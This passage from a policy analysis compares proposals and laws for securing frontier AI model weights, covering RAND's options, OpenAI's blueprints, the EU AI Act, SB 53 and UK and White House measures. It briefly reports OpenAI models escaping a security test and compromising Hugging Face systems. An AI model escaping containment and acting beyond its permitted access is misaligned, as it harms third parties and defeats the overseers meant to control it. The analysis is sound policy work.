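
| Option | Who takes part | Who checks | Strongest penalty | RAND's security rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal standards set by Congress | Every developer of high-risk models | Government inspectors and hackers | Suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Outside assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
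| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside assessors and an industry committee | Public loss of the certificate | Medium to low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Developers that are willing | No formal checks | None | Low |

Under the first option, a new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers into tiers by risk, approve their security plans and require quarterly reports. It would also protect employees who reported violations. According to the paper, this is the only option with much chance of enforcing protection against nation-states, but also the most expensive for industry.

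They don't recommend one option for every situation. They argue that strict federal rules may be justified if policymakers think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and milder rules if policymakers think the danger is smaller. The ratings are judgments, and the interviews took place in early 2025, before models like Mythos Preview. Since then, the evidence that a stolen model could help attackers has become much stronger, which favours strict federal rules, at least for models that are good at hacking.

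The second option, attaching security rules to federal sales, relies on developers wanting to sell to the government and on the government wanting to buy. This weakness was harder to see in 2025. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A security rule attached only to federal sales would have had much less effect on Anthropic after that, just before the company built one of the models most worth stealing.

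The options can be combined. Under the fourth option, the government would share intelligence, offer its own hackers to test defences and let developers use its staff-vetting programmes. A private company will struggle to tell whether a foreign intelligence service has approached an engineer, so this help would be valuable even if security standards were compulsory.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, asks governments to require model developers, hosts that run models, companies that build services on them, and users to secure the systems they each control. OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief advantage before strong hacking tools become widely available, and that governments should use the time to fix old problems such as insecure software and weak access controls. OpenAI cites an incident in which its own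 models got out of a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

Including hosts fills a gap. Fireworks AI, where intruders reached customers' incomplete models in October, mainly runs models for other companies. A rule that covered only frontier developers might not have applied to it, even though the files it held could have been worth stealing. Duties for users make sense when the user is a bank with early access to a hacking model, but they would be much harder to justify for someone who uses a chatbot for everyday tasks.

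OpenAI had been asking for legislation for months. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a national framework based on state laws in California, New York and Illinois, with CAISI as the main federal institution. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed the preference for CAISI over the NSA. In September, the company asked Congress for mandatory rules based on a model's capabilities, including independent assessment and testing before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

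OpenAI's April plan suggested basing access on a user's identity, purpose and security. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the most trusted users would get stronger models but also more monitoring, and that OpenAI wanted to be able to withdraw access after misuse. Anthropic introduced similar levels of access in October.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in much of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes OpenAI's offer of AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential American services. If governments push those operators to modernise their defences, some will become paying customers. A single federal rule could also cost OpenAI less to comply with than many state rules, and smaller rivals would find it harder to afford a comparable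 security team.

But OpenAI would also have to obey the rules, and independent assessors might find embarrassing faults. The gap at hosting companies also exists regardless of who points it out. A sensible test of each proposal is whether it would still be worth adopting if OpenAI sold nothing to hospitals or utilities. Imposing security duties on hosting companies easily passes this test. Spending public money on AI tools for defenders passes only if operators can choose other suppliers or spend the money on staff to install patches.

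### Duties in force and promises to add more

| Measure | Who has to comply | Weights | Insiders | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU | Yes | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes, through a published plan | Yes, through the same plan | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
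| US defence procurement | Companies with the relevant contracts | Yes, under AI requirements that Congress ordered in 2025 | Yes, under the same requirements | The company, outside assessors or the Pentagon | Loss of contracts, or a fraud suit |
| UK plans of October 2026 | Not settled for AI developers | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not settled | Not settled for the new duties |
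| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies that signed | No reported commitment | No reported commitment | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to protect both the model and the equipment it runs on. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A chapter of the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The provider sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. It then takes measures to meet that goal, such as encrypting unreleased weights, limiting who can read them and checking the backgrounds of people who might gain access.

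Providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these providers. Companies that signed also agreed to report a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five days.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. The law doesn't say how good the protection has to be, so a modest plan is easier to comply with than an ambitious one.

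Its reporting rule is narrower than Europe's. A developer has to report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. If a criminal group copied a model in March and used it to shut down a hospital in June, the developer might not have to report the theft under this rule until somebody was hurt. The law also treats the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview differently from theft, because the group never had the weights.

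The penalties also differ widely. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $300 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, about an hour of that developer's revenue. A fine of that size would hardly affect its budget, though publishing a false plan could still damage its reputation.

**US defence contracts.** Older rules protect sensitive government information that a contractor holds. They don't automatically cover a developer's own weights, even if the Pentagon uses the model. To address this, Congress told the Pentagon in the defence act of December 2025 to develop physical and computer security requirements for the AI it buys. These are to cover theft, tampering and insider threats, with particular attention to the most capable systems. A requirement binds a company only once it is in that company's contract, so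 this route has the same weakness as RAND's second option.

**The United Kingdom.** On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that many details were still being worked out. As introduced in 2025, the bill extended security duties to large data centres and many IT service companies, with fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The amendments could therefore use existing regulators and penalties if ministers decide to include developers.

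Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the effect of a reporting duty will depend on who it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". She also wants companies to monitor what AI agents do, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Reports of near misses would be useful too. For example, a report that someone guessed the name of a restricted model but failed to log in could help other developers prevent a successful attempt.

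The rest of the British plan is mostly about defending the government's own systems. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that two pilot schemes have used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time for fixing known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Saving those 42 days helps defenders who need to install patches quickly more than most of the reductions in review time that American companies lobbied for. Narayan also announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, after the Trump administration blocked access for testers outside the United States.

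The six companies that signed the September accord at the White House promised controls on what their models can do, including a commitment to stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, Mascellino reports. The accord provides for an outside auditor, who could find that a model had escaped a test without checking who could copy its weights. The companies could fix this themselves by adding theft and insider risk to the auditor's work.

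Of the five measures, the European one comes closest to a general duty to protect weights. It applies broadly, explicitly covers insiders and carries a fine that would be significant even for a large company. The main uncertainty is enforcement, because the Commission has had its powers for only a few months and needs enough security specialists to check whether a developer's servers are as secure as its written plan claims.

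### Fixed rules or tested results

Legislators can require AI developers to take specific security measures or to achieve a security outcome. For example, a law could require two people to approve every copy of the weights, and an inspector could check compliance from a log. A law could instead require that a professional criminal group be unable to steal the weights. This leaves the developer free to choose its methods, but someone has to judge whether they are sufficient before such a group attempts a theft.

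Fixed rules for AI security can go out of date quickly. For example, a law might limit how much data a developer's systems can send out, based on the size of the model's full file. If thieves learned to compress the file, they could copy it far sooner than legislators had expected, even if the developer complied with the law.

Rules about results have the opposite problem, since a company can describe almost any defence as adequate. The chemical programme dealt with this by having federal inspectors judge each plant's plan. Mitch and colleagues favour combining both kinds of rule in their federal standards, which seems right. The law could require a few basic measures that are unlikely to become outdated, such as individual logins, few copies of the model and prompt reports of theft. For everything else, it could require the developer to withstand an attack by an independent team with a set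 budget and an employee's login. A regulator could raise the budget as real attackers improved, without rewriting the law.

### Public or classified standards

Secret standards hide a developer's defences from attackers, but they would also stop a hospital from checking whether its supplier met them. The unpublished White House framework already causes problems of this kind. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out, for example, that outsiders can't tell whether the framework lets developers share models with foreign governments.

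The nuclear industry has dealt for decades with the problem of making security requirements public without helping attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand, but withholds the details of their numbers and weapons. The requirement that plants undergo mock attacks is also public, but only people who need the results learn about a particular plant's weaknesses.

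AI regulators could divide the material in the same way, publishing the type of attacker developers must defend against, the duty to test and the penalty for failing, while keeping the test methods and each company's weaknesses secret. SB 53 already lets developers redact parts of their plans to protect security, provided they describe the kind of material they removed. Companies might also redact facts that are only embarrassing, so a regulator needs to see the full version.

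### The burden on smaller firms

Much of the cost of security doesn't depend on a company's size. If a programme of guards, specialists and tests costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Large developers could afford to support a rule that would drive small competitors out of the market.

California's SB 53 spares small companies most of its duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue. But a small company with few customers could build a model that is good enough at hacking to be worth stealing. Thresholds based on computing power could also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it. Testing each model's abilities would identify the dangerous ones more accurately, but every small firm would then have to pay for at least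 a basic test.

Shared facilities could reduce the cost further. A small developer might train and store its model in a data centre that had already passed inspection, much as companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies can build on an approved provider's security. The developer would still have to manage its own staff and logins. Storing several developers' models in one place would make the host a more valuable target, which is another reason to regulate hosts directly.

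### Developers that publish their weights

The EU's code ends a developer's duty to protect a model once the developer publishes the weights, since there is then no point in guarding them. It also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by six or seven months, the duty to protect a closed model may end after about that long.

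This exemption fits the argument that theft matters most while a model is ahead of its rivals, but it is less suited to the danger of sabotage. A water company may still use a two-year-old model to check its pump software, and an intruder who altered that model could hide a flaw. The exemption would be safer if it covered only theft, and developers still had to protect a model from tampering for as long as customers rely on it.

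Security rules could also give developers an incentive to publish their models, since they would no longer have to pay to guard a model once it was public. This would be perverse if the model had dangerous hacking abilities. Yet banning the publication of such models would be a much larger step than requiring developers to guard them, and security experts disagree about whether it would help. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders gain more than attackers from wide access because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. He wants American companies to release open-weight models more aggressively, and thinks skilled attackers avoid closed models because developers can monitor and block them.

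His argument is strongest for defenders who can act quickly, such as a software company that checks its code before release, and much weaker for a power plant that has to wait nine months to install a patch.

Legislators could leave that dispute for later and still require every developer, open or closed, to protect a model until it decides to publish. The delay gives the developer time to test the model and warn the makers of vulnerable software. Theft would deprive the developer of that decision, and an open-weight company has as much reason as a closed one to prevent it. An American law of this kind would not reach Chinese developers, but the European Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. These include most of the largest open-weight companies, if their models meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk.
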